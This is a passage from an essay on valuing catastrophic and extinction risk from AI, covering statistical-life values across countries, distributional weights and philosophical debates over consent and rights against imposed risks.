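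Extinction still accounts for most of the expected deaths unless it is very unlikely. A 10 per cent chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as a 1-in-80,000 chance of losing all 8 billion people. Even the median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction by 2100 above 1 in 80,000, and on that estimate it outweighs the smaller disaster.

But the calculations are more trustworthy for the smaller disasters. Most people would survive to inherit from the dead and to have children, so the VSL needs less adjustment, and the weight given to future generations matters much less as long as society recovers. We also have some experience of such disasters. Covid-19 killed 1.3 million Americans, a loss of $13 trillion at $10 million per life. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), Martin and Pindyck used the VSL to estimate that people would give up 10 per cent or more of their yearly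 consumption to avoid major pandemics.

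## Who is counted, and whose money sets the value

Weil's damages, like most of the worldwide totals so far, use an American value of about $10 million for every life. People with little money can't pay much for safety, so economists who estimate the VSL country by country get far lower figures for poor countries.

### The price of a life in a rich and a poor country

The usual method starts from the American VSL and scales it by income:

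VSL = US VSL × (income per head / US income per head)^η

Eta (η) is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 per cent. Viscusi and Masterman applied the formula to 189 countries with an elasticity of 1 (*Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, 2017). Starting from a VSL of $9.6 million for the United States, they estimated $275,000 for India and $45,000 for Burundi.

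Figures for low- and middle-income countries are mostly extrapolations. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, found only 26 studies from the 172 countries they classed as low- or middle-income. The extrapolated values depend heavily on the choice of income elasticity. For an average low-income country, Viscusi and Masterman get $931,000 with the elasticity they estimate within the United States (0.52), $107,000 with an elasticity of 1, and about $1,000 with an elasticity of 2.

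Two hypothetical safeguards against AI-assisted attacks on hospitals illustrate how such figures affect a decision. One would save 1,000 American lives on average and cost $5 billion. The other would save 1,000 Tanzanian lives and cost $1 billion. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* values a life at $8.5 million for the United States, about $240,000 for Tanzania and $2.7 million for the world as a whole.

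| | American safeguard | Tanzanian safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Benefit at each country's own VSL | $8.5 billion (passes) | $0.24 billion (fails) |
| Benefit at the world VSL | $2.7 billion (fails) | $2.7 billion (passes) |

Only the American safeguard is worth buying with separate values, and only the Tanzanian one with the world value. Both are worth buying if the American value is used for everyone.

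At these values, a 1-in-10,000 cut in risk is worth $850 to an American and $24 to a Tanzanian. The Tanzanian figure is low largely because $24 buys things a poor household badly needs, not because Tanzanians care less about staying alive. Using the low figure protects Tanzanians if they have to pay for the safeguard themselves. The world value would justify charging each of them up to $270 for the same cut in risk. Income per head there was $920 in 2015, and most people would rather spend the money on food or a clinic.

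This defence fails when somebody else creates the danger. If an American company exposes a Tanzanian to a 1-in-10,000 risk and values that risk at $24, the low figure makes the company's project look cheaper but saves the Tanzanian no money.

The OECD recommends separate values for each country by default. It accepts that a single value may suit policies shared by a group such as the European Union, or problems that affect many countries, such as climate change. Most climate studies still use separate values. Like climate change, AI risk crosses borders. Using the OECD's world value reduces the total value of 8 billion lives from $80 quadrillion to $21.6 quadrillion, and Weil's charge for a 1-in-a-million risk of extinction from $80 billion to $21.6 billion.

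### Leaving out foreigners

Many of the spending calculations count only Americans, which shrinks the benefits far more than the choice of VSL does. Using the superforecasters' estimates and valuing every life at $7 million, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* puts the value of removing a hundredth of the risk of AI extinction by 2050 at $89.1 billion worldwide and $3.4 billion for the United States alone. Scaling the worldwide figure by the ratio of the OECD's world VSL to its American VSL lowers it to about $28 billion. A $20 billion project would pass a cost-benefit test on either worldwide figure but fail if only Americans count.

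Leaving out foreigners is a cautious assumption when a government is deciding how much to spend on safety, as in Shulman and Thornley's analysis, but it is reckless when the government is deciding how much risk to allow.

If an AI system would bring Americans $10 trillion but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone, the expected loss at the OECD's values would be $2.9 trillion for Americans and $21.6 trillion for the world. The United States would approve the system if it counted only American gains and losses, but if everyone's are counted, the system should go ahead only if people elsewhere gain at least $11.6 trillion. Population size cancels out of Jones's stopping rule, but not when one country gets the gains and every country bears the risk.

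### When the gains go to a few

The gains may be just as uneven within a country. In Jones's growth model, everyone has the same consumption, so one person represents the whole population. Extinction would kill everyone, but the income from AI may go mostly to the people who own the companies, chips and data centres.

A small change to the model shows how much this matters. With gamma at 2, utility in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c, where today's consumption is 1. Say that AI doubles average consumption in one step, at a one-off risk of extinction. If everyone's consumption doubles, utility rises from 6 to 6.5, and the highest risk worth taking is

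1 − 6/6.5 = 7.7%

If a tenth of the population owns the AI and takes the entire gain, their consumption rises to 11 times today's level while everyone else's stays the same. A planner who averages everyone's utility gets only 6.09, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 1.5 per cent.

| Who gets the gain | Highest risk for owners | Highest risk for everyone else | Highest risk for a planner who adds up utility |
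|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Owners take it all | 13% | None | 1.5% |
| Owners take it all and others lose a tenth of their consumption | 13% | They refuse even a safe AI | Refuses even a safe AI |

Average consumption doubles in every row, so the total gain in dollars is the same in all three. In the last row, the planner should turn down an AI that doubles average consumption and carries no risk, because the small losses of nine people outweigh the tenth person's enormous gain.

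The example starts everyone at the same level of consumption, which overstates the risk that owners of capital would accept, because they are already rich. Someone whose consumption rises from 5 times today's average to 15 times would accept a risk of only 1.9 per cent. If the people building AI are willing to take much larger risks, they must have a lower gamma, a lower estimate of the danger, or some aim other than their own consumption.

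### The old, the sick and the young

People with fewer years left to live have more reason to accept AI risk in exchange for medical progress. If a successful AI would give everyone 20 more years, and years count equally whenever they come, a person with 60 years left should accept a risk of death of up to 25 per cent. The limit rises to 67 per cent for someone with ten years left and 95 per cent for a patient with one year left.

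By this reasoning, poor people should also be more willing to go ahead, because they have fewer years left on average, but only if the treatments reach them. Someone who can never afford the treatments bears the same risk of extinction without the benefit.

The same decision applies to everyone, so an analyst must combine these preferences. Suppose a 75-year-old has ten years left and a 20-year-old has 60. Together they have 70 years without AI and 110 with it, so if the analyst simply adds up their years, the highest acceptable risk is 36 per cent. The younger person would object to any risk above 25 per cent, while the older one would accept nearly twice the combined limit.

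Many philosophers think that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. This can raise or lower the limit, depending on who counts as worse off. Bostrom thinks it is the person with less time left. If each of that person's years counts double, the limit rises to 43 per cent. If it is instead the person who has lived less so far, the 20-year-old's years count double and the limit drops to 32 per cent. Both views treat a 20-year-old with a fatal illness as worse off, since that person has had little life and has little left.

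### Distributional weights

Economists can apply the same priority to money by counting a poorer person's dollar or pound for more. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising policies, gives this formula:

weight = (median income / group's median income)^1.3

The 1.3 is an estimate of the same quantity as gamma in Jones's models. Analysts first adjust incomes for household size and make-up. A group with half the median income then gets a weight of 2.46, and a group with twice the median gets 0.41.

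Consider an AI system that replaces call-centre staff. Shareholders on twice the median income gain £100 million, and workers on half the median lose £60 million. The unweighted total is a gain of £40 million. The weighted total is

0.41 × £100 million − 2.46 × £60 million = −£107 million

Weights give strange results if analysts also apply them to separate national VSLs. Tanzania's VSL is about a 35th of the American one. An exponent of 1 would give Tanzanians 35 times the weight of Americans, so a death in either country would count the same. The British exponent of 1.3 would give them about 103 times the weight, so a Tanzanian death would count almost three times as much as an American one. That is hard to defend, because the method gives no reason to think poorer people lose more by dying. The problem arises because the two estimates are inconsistent. In a model like Jones's, the VSL's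 income elasticity has to be higher than gamma, but here the elasticity is 1 and gamma is 1.3. Analysts can avoid the problem by using a single VSL for everyone and applying weights only to money.

The United States briefly tried weights. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation, revised Circular A-4, its instructions to agencies on cost-benefit analysis. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025) report in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the revision suggested weights with an exponent of 1.4 and let agencies decide when to analyse distribution. Agencies still had to publish the unweighted figures, but they could treat the weighted ones as their main result unless those were less informative. The revision exempted risks of death from the weights, so agencies would still use a single dollar value for American lives.

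The weights fell steeply as income rose. With a median household income of $75,000, a dollar for a household with an income of $1 million counts for less than 3 cents, so $100 billion of AI profits going to such households would add less than $3 billion to the weighted total. All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis opposed the weights in a joint letter to OMB.

Febrizio and colleagues note that the revision also required agencies to count effects on foreigners living abroad in some cases, with a separate figure for US citizens and residents where practical. Early in 2025 the White House directed OMB by executive order to revoke the revision and restore the older version, and OMB did so in February.

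OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2003) is the version now in force. It calls for an unweighted total of costs and benefits, with a separate description of who gains and who loses. The main analysis covers US citizens and residents, and agencies report any effects abroad separately.

British analysts may still use weights, but HM Treasury requires them to show the unweighted results too. It asks for the fullest analysis when redistribution is the aim of a policy or the effects on different groups are very large. Its appraisals normally cover only UK residents, except for those of foreign aid. Under either country's rules, the main total for an AI safety programme would leave out most of the people a global catastrophe could kill.

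### Should taxes do the sharing?

The OECD leaves weights out of its recommendations because it finds no agreement on why or how to use them. Many economists object that weights are a wasteful way to help the poor. A weight of 2.46 would justify taking £2 from taxpayers on the median income to give a household on half the median a safety improvement worth £1 to it. Giving the household £1.50 in cash instead would leave both it and the taxpayers better off. On this view, governments should choose the policies with the largest total gain and use taxes and benefits to share it out.

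This is good advice for a rule requiring chimney filters, because the sums are small, a tax system already exists, and people who lose from one regulation may gain from the next. For AI, the argument depends much more on whether the gains will be shared.

In the example with the owners, a 5 per cent risk of extinction is worth taking if everyone shares the gain equally, and far too high if the owners keep it. Suppose the government will either share the gain fully or not at all. The gamble is then worth taking only if the chance of sharing is above 55 per cent. An analyst who leaves distribution to the tax system in effect assumes that this chance is 100 per cent.

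The same gamble easily passes the potential compensation test. A person who doesn't own the AI would need a 46 per cent rise in consumption to accept a 5 per cent risk of death. Paying that to the nine-tenths of the population who are not owners would take 42 per cent of the total gain, and the owners would still consume almost seven times as much as today. The gamble passes the test even if the owners pay nothing, in which case nine in ten people take a 5 per cent risk of death for no benefit.

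The timing makes compensation harder to rely on. Nobody can pay or be paid after extinction, so the money has to come from the gains in a future where the AI works. By then the risk is over, the owners no longer need anyone's agreement, and their wealth may help them block the tax. No government can tax them on behalf of the whole world, so people in Tanzania would be relying on foreign aid.

Governments could leave less of the decision to later politicians by acquiring shares in AI companies before a dangerous launch. The shares would pay out without a new tax, but people in countries that held none would not benefit.

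## Rights, consent and risks imposed on others

Giving people shares in AI companies would spread the gains, but it would not make the risk voluntary. A roofer who takes a job with an added 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year for an extra $1,000 has agreed to the risk and is paid for it. If an AI developer exposes a bystander to the same risk, the bystander has not agreed to it and may not be compensated. At a VSL of $10 million, both risks count as a $1,000 cost in a cost-benefit analysis.

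Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002) argue in *Pricing the Priceless* that numerically equal risks do not always deserve equal treatment. They compare a day of downhill skiing, a day of construction work, and drinking about 20 litres of water with as much arsenic as US rules once allowed. Each carries slightly less than a 1-in-a-million chance of death. Skiers choose their risk freely. Construction workers choose theirs to some extent, but many need the money and know little about the hazards. Nobody has agreed to arsenic in the tap water, so they think the government should address that risk first. The risk an AI developer imposes on the public is much more like the arsenic than the skiing, because the public has not agreed to it.

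### Buying safety or selling it

Cost-benefit analysts usually ask what people would pay to avoid a risk, which assumes that the developer is free to impose it unless the people in danger pay the developer not to. If analysts instead ask how much compensation those people would accept for bearing the risk, they assume that people are free to refuse it. Choosing between the two questions therefore means taking a view on whether the developer or the people in danger hold the right.

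Growiec and Prettner asked what people would pay to remove the danger from an AI that nobody could stop. In one case, they would pay 87 per cent of their consumption. That shows how bad the risk is for them, but if people have a right to refuse the risk, they should not have to pay anything to remove it.

In the standard model, the amount people would pay to avoid a risk differs greatly from the amount they would demand to accept it only when the risk is large, such as an even chance of death. In practice, people tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, as Sunstein (2013) points out in *The value of a statistical life*. Sunstein imagines people who would pay $25 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 risk but want $100 to take on a new one. Suppose an AI system worth $20 billion imposed that risk on all 340 million Americans. The harm would be valued at $8.5 billion using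 the $25 figure and $34 billion using the $100 figure, so the system would pass a cost-benefit test only with the lower figure.

Sunstein thinks wage studies avoid this problem. If dangerous work pays $600 more, that sum is both what workers gain by taking the risk and what they give up by avoiding it. Research on wages appears to show no gap between the two. But people who would want much more money take other jobs. Suppose half of a town's workers would accept a 1-in-10,000 risk for $1,000 a year and the other half only for $3,000. If employers can fill the dangerous jobs from the first half, the jobs pay $1,000 extra and an economist infers a VSL of $10 million. An AI risk would fall on the whole town, whose average price is $2,000, or $20 million per statistical life.

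Even an accurate price is not the same as permission. The philosopher Robert Nozick explains why in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose a developer would pay up to $500 for the right to expose you to some risk, and you would agree for $100. If you can refuse, you can bargain, and may end up with $300. If the developer can go ahead and compensate you afterwards, you get $100, just enough to leave you no worse off, and the developer keeps all the gain from the exchange. (Under the potential compensation test, you don't even get the $100.)

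Nozick adds that some dangers frighten people even if they expect full compensation. Someone who hears that a stranger may break their arm next month, and will pay them generously if that happens, still spends the month afraid. The stranger could compensate the victims for their fear as well as their injuries, but people who were afraid and escaped injury would get nothing.

### How small a risk can violate a right?

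Most people think they have a right not to be killed, but whether they also have a right not to be exposed to a small risk of death is much harder to say. Nozick considers a cut-off, where imposing a risk violates someone's rights if the expected harm (its probability multiplied by its size) is high enough. But in the natural rights tradition he defends, stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. Since that tradition sets no minimum for harms that are certain, there is no obvious way for it to set one for risks. Nozick admits that nobody has produced a satisfactory theory.

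Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, tests the idea that imposing a risk on someone infringes their rights, using the example of a man who clears his land by throwing logs onto the public highway. A neighbour who walks there every morning sees a log in time and steps over it. If any risk infringes a right, the man has also infringed the rights of someone in Hong Kong who might have flown in and tripped. If only high risks do, it is unclear how high the risk must be, and of which harm, since the neighbour might have suffered a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck.

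Thomson concludes that people have a claim not to be harmed, but that we don't need to give them a further claim against risk to explain why endangering them is wrong. Playing Russian roulette on someone who never finds out is wrong because it puts them in great danger without justification. On this account, an AI developer who gambles with everyone's lives infringes 8 billion people's claims not to be harmed if the gamble kills everyone, and nobody's if it succeeds. The gamble would be wrong in either case without a good enough reason, but Thomson accepts that there can be good reasons to impose even a high risk.

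The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that being put at risk can itself be a harm, because people need enough safe options to plan their own lives and a risk takes some of those options away. He compares imposing a risk to laying traps where someone might walk. Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* sets out Oberdiek's argument and rejects it. A review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, objects that risk limits people's options only metaphorically, since someone who doesn't know about a risk and never comes to harm can do everything they could have done without it. The trap comparison fits extinction better than local dangers in one respect, because a person who learns that a nearby factory is dangerous may be able to move away, but nowhere would be safe from an AI that could kill everyone.

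### Why people can't refuse every risk

The strongest objection to these views is that almost everything people do puts others in some danger. If each person could veto any risk to themselves, nobody could drive, fly or heat a house with coal. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. In *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith gives the example of making toast, which has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, yet nobody thinks the neighbour has a right to stop it.

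In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm examines two possible solutions to the problem: that only risks above some threshold violate a right, and that people may sometimes infringe a right if they compensate for it.

Smith gives two objections to the view that imposing a risk violates a right only if the risk exceeds some threshold. In the first, the threshold is 1 in 500,000 and there are 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, one of which holds a single bullet. Someone picks a revolver at random, aims it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger for fun. The risk is 1 in 600,000, below the threshold, but the act is still outrageous. In the second, which Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man has to dispose of a toxic chemical. He can tip it into a pond he shares with one neighbour, who then faces a 1-in-1,000 risk of harm, or into a river, where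 a million people each face a 1-in-a-million risk. If the threshold lies between those figures, only using the pond violates a right. Yet if the risks from the river are independent, using it carries about a 63 per cent chance of harming somebody.

Extinction risk is different because everyone would die together. If an AI system has a 1-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the chance that it kills anybody through extinction is also only 1 in a million. But the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, the same as if each of 8 billion people faced a separate 1-in-a-million risk. A limit on each person's risk doesn't account for that toll in either case.

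McCarthy therefore gives up the threshold. On his view, every imposed risk infringes a right, but a good enough reason can justify it, just as someone who suddenly falls ill may take another person's spare medicine without permission when there is no other way to survive. Critics reply that a neighbour's rights offer little protection if wanting toast is enough to justify infringing them.

Nozick suggests that society allows mining and railways because they are valuable enough, even though they may endanger passers-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette using a gun with enough chambers. Smith doubts that value to society explains why we allow such activities but not the game, because making toast would be just as innocent if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and playing Russian roulette on strangers would be no better if it were a cherished tradition.

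Smith would judge some risks by how abnormal the harm would be, as well as by how probable it is. When a toaster burns down a house, something has gone wrong that needs explaining, but when someone pulls the trigger of a revolver with a bullet in it and it fires, nothing has malfunctioned. On this view, judging the risk from AI depends partly on whether a catastrophe would be a freak malfunction or an unsurprising result of building systems that nobody knows how to control. Researchers disagree about that at least as much as about the probability.

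### A fair exchange of risks

Most people accept the danger from traffic partly because they benefit from having traffic. The legal philosopher Charles Fried argued that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death, since each gains the freedom to pursue their own aims in return. Nozick finds this only roughly fair, because a child killed by such a risk never gets an adult's share of the benefits.

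In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) starts from a right not to be put at risk and looks for a test of when it can be overridden. Larger total benefits aren't enough, because then one person could endanger another for profit. But requiring the endangered person to gain from each particular act would be too strict, since she gains nothing from strangers' driving. Hansson therefore lets people exchange risks. For example, she may live beside a factory whose products she never uses, while someone far away lives beside the factory that supplies her. But a society could pass that test even if one class did all the dangerous work and was barely better off than it would be outside society. Hansson's final rule therefore requires the risk to be part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

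Hansson's rule can give a different answer from adding up gains and losses. In the earlier case of the 75-year-old and the 20-year-old, adding up their years justified a risk of up to 36 per cent, but the younger person gained only if the risk was below 25 per cent. A 30 per cent risk is therefore too high under the rule, even though it increases their total years. An AI that leaves nine people in ten with a 5 per cent risk and no benefit also fails the rule, although it passes the potential compensation test.

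Like drivers, AI developers and their families face the danger too. But most people can drive, while only a few companies can build the most advanced AI. Since most people have no comparable risk to impose in return, any fair exchange would have to come from sharing the benefits.

The rule does not specify who decides what counts as an advantage. If people can judge for themselves, those who refuse even tiny risks, like half the participants in the experiment with a billion pills, regain their veto. If an analyst judges for them, the analyst needs the same disputed figures as before for the probability of disaster and the value of what people stand to gain.

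*Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson 2000), an earlier talk, describes an apparent double standard. Economists often apply a strict test that counts a change as an improvement only if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A tax that moves money from the rich to a poor woman fails this test if it leaves the rich worse off. Yet risk analysts will let the same rich people endanger her against her will if they gain enough. Economists themselves get around the strict test with the potential compensation test, so the double standard also exists within economics.

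### The defence of putting a price on risk

Sunstein's defence of the VSL also begins with respect for individuals. Suppose that everyone in a town would pay up to $60 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 risk of cancer from the drinking water. A new filter would eliminate the risk but add $100 to each water bill. If the council installs the filter, it forces people to buy something worth less to them than its price. They might have spent the money on food, education, or protection from a larger danger. Sunstein calls cases like this, in which the people protected pay the full cost, the "Easy Cases".

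As with the Tanzanian safeguard, a higher value of a statistical life would not help poor people who had to pay for the protection themselves, so Sunstein would offer them a subsidy instead. He assumes that people understand the risk, but makes an exception for those who lack information or make predictable mistakes.

Heinzerling and Ackerman object to putting any price on a life. They note that nobody can buy the right to kill a person for $6.3 million, the value of a statistical life they quote, and argue that if a life is beyond price, so is a millionth of one. That would imply that no small risk of death is worth taking for convenience, yet people cross busy roads to save a few minutes. They are more persuasive when they point out that people's choices about their own safety do not show how much they value the life of a child or a stranger.

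A government that refuses to put a dollar value on a life still implies one through its decisions. If it turns down a $1 billion safety rule that would save 50 lives, it has treated each life as worth less than $20 million. If it then adopts a rule that costs $100 million per life saved, the same money could have saved five times as many people at the rejected rule's cost per life. Sunstein (2005), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, warns that without some sense of costs and benefits, regulators are making "a stab in the dark".

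Supporters of pricing lives often cite research that concluded the United States could save as many as 60,000 more lives a year, at no extra cost, by moving money to the cheapest measures. Heinzerling and Ackerman reply that the data behind such claims include pollution controls the government never proposed, such as one for pulp mills at $99 billion per year of life saved. They also think officials can have good reasons to spend more on some lives than others, for example because the people in danger never agreed to the risk. The price per life implied by a decision does not show whether those reasons were good.

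The water filter argument is much weaker when applied to an AI developer, which collects revenue from a risk that falls on everyone. If it is wrong to make people buy safety for $100 when it is worth $60 to them, it also seems wrong for a company to make them sell their safety for $60 when they want $100. Sunstein recognises that respect for choice gives no clear answer when some people benefit and others pay. He still thinks regulators should follow cost-benefit analysis unless there is a compelling reason not to, mainly because welfare is so hard to measure directly.

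Sunstein also concedes that people are citizens as well as consumers. Heinzerling and Ackerman give an example from the philosopher Mark Sagoff, whose students opposed a ski resort in a wilderness but would have skied there if someone built it. Similarly, a person might use an AI model every day and still vote to stop its developer from building a more dangerous one, but their spending would reveal only their preference for using the model.

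### Large, permanent and privately imposed risks

Governments have a practical reason to add up expected deaths when they make many decisions about common dangers. Hansson gives the example of a region that expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without. With numbers that large, chance mostly evens out, and the rule will save about 100 people a year. Hansson points out that chance can't even out in this way for a nuclear war, and the same is true of human extinction. Expected values may still be the best guide to a single gamble, but their defenders can't appeal to long-run averages.

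The common objection that adding up deaths can justify sacrificing one person to save others does not apply to extinction. Hansson imagines a gas leak that a manager can stop by sending in a repairman, who has a 90 per cent chance of dying, or by venting the gas, which exposes 10,000 neighbours to a 1-in-1,000 risk of death each. Venting leads to ten expected deaths instead of 0.9, yet a reasonable manager might refuse to send the repairman. Extinction would not single anyone out in this way, and imposing a risk of it is unfair because of who gains from the risk and who decides to take it.

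Compensation is often a good compromise for dangers less final than extinction. Endörfer argues that forbidding highly beneficial activities would sacrifice too much, and that making people pay for the harm they cause helps. Nobody could be compensated after extinction. For such cases, *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to risk more harm than anyone could realistically repair. Read strictly, this principle would forbid any project with the slightest chance of causing extinction, so it would need a minimum probability below which it does not apply.

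Sunstein also addresses his defence to governments, which are supposed to weigh everyone's interests. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies are choosing the acceptable level of risk themselves. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only estimate the risk, and public institutions should decide how much to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the dangers of everyday life. A 1 per cent chance of extinction within ten years, the starting risk in Jones's spending model, is about ten times that limit.

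Khlaaf and West write mainly about military AI and regard the danger of extinction as speculative. They object that companies use this danger, and talk of an arms race with China, to justify looser safety standards. But their argument about who should decide applies even more strongly if the danger is real. When Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, the company chose both the delay and its length. Many people would welcome that decision, but the company could also have chosen not to wait.

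People who stop a company from imposing such a risk do not necessarily owe it compensation for lost profits. Nozick, who generally opposed regulation, considers a manufacturer that wants to use an efficient but very dangerous process. He thinks the neighbours clearly owe the manufacturer nothing if they prevent it from doing so.

### Who could agree on everyone's behalf?

Häggström complained that Bostrom never mentions consent, but getting everyone's actual consent is impossible. If 99.9 per cent of the world agreed to a launch, 8 million people would still refuse, and young children could not give a meaningful answer. Hansson argues that a rule of actual consent would produce "a society of stalemates", in which everyone blocks everyone else. This is a powerful objection to a veto on every risk, but a weaker one to a veto on a few exceptional projects, since daily life could continue without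 them. Even a veto limited to those projects would let one stubborn person overrule billions.

Some philosophers look instead to hypothetical consent, or what people would agree to if they chose the rules under fair conditions. Hansson replies that the answer depends on how those people deal with uncertainty, which philosophers have never settled. People who wanted the highest life expectancy would accept any risk up to Bostrom's 97 per cent limit, while people who followed maximin would accept none. The hypothetical agreement therefore adds nothing to the decision rule the philosopher assumed.

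Democratic authorisation does not require everyone to agree. In Thomson's example of the logs, if the town had set aside a stretch of highway for dumping, throwing a log there would not be wrong, even though the neighbour still chose to walk there. For AI, a legislature could set the highest acceptable risk and require independent experts to confirm that a system was below it. Debate also lets people learn and change their minds. Heinzerling and Ackerman cite the philosopher Henry Richardson's objection that cost-benefit analysis takes people's preferences as fixed before debate begins.

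A vote has limits too. The neighbour can take another road, and the town can change its rule after an accident, but people can't avoid a risk of extinction or change the rule afterward. A majority could also approve a gamble that benefits only its own members, so a vote doesn't satisfy Hansson's requirement that everyone get a fair share of the benefits. A vote by the US Congress would leave out most of the people at risk, and an international agreement would represent many of them only through governments they did not choose.

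### The people AI might have saved

Refusing a technology can also cause deaths. Sunstein makes this objection to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against serious dangers before the evidence is certain. He argues that there are risks on all sides, so a principle that forbids creating risks also forbids many precautions. Bostrom's estimate that each year without superintelligence results in 56 million deaths is an extreme example, although it assumes that the AI would work and cure ageing.

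Many rights theorists would not treat deaths from old age that happen because a government refused a dangerous AI as equivalent to deaths caused by launching one. Thomson holds that nobody has a claim to be saved. On that view, the people who die of old age have lost something of enormous value, but the government has not killed them. Their deaths still matter. Thomson thinks that if a baby is left on a doorstep in the cold, the person inside ought to save it even though it has no claim to be saved.

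The distinction between killing and failing to save can greatly change the result of a cost-benefit analysis. If causing a death is ten times as bad as failing to prevent one, the cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay in Bostrom's calculation falls from about 0.7 percentage points to about 0.07. The factor of ten is illustrative, and Sunstein's objection suggests that regulators should be wary of using any such factor.

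Besides failing to save people, a ban stops willing developers from offering a cure to willing patients. This would be a strong objection to a ban if the cure endangered only those who took it. But launching an AI system that endangers everyone is closer to forcing others to join a risky medical trial, which they may reasonably refuse.

A society that blocks a dangerous AI might still owe something to the patients the AI might have cured. Nozick discusses a driver with epilepsy who loses the right to drive so that others can be safer, though he might never have hurt anyone. Nozick is drawn to the idea that those who gain from the ban should compensate him for the loss, for example by paying for taxis. Society could similarly compensate the patients by spending far more on safer medical research.
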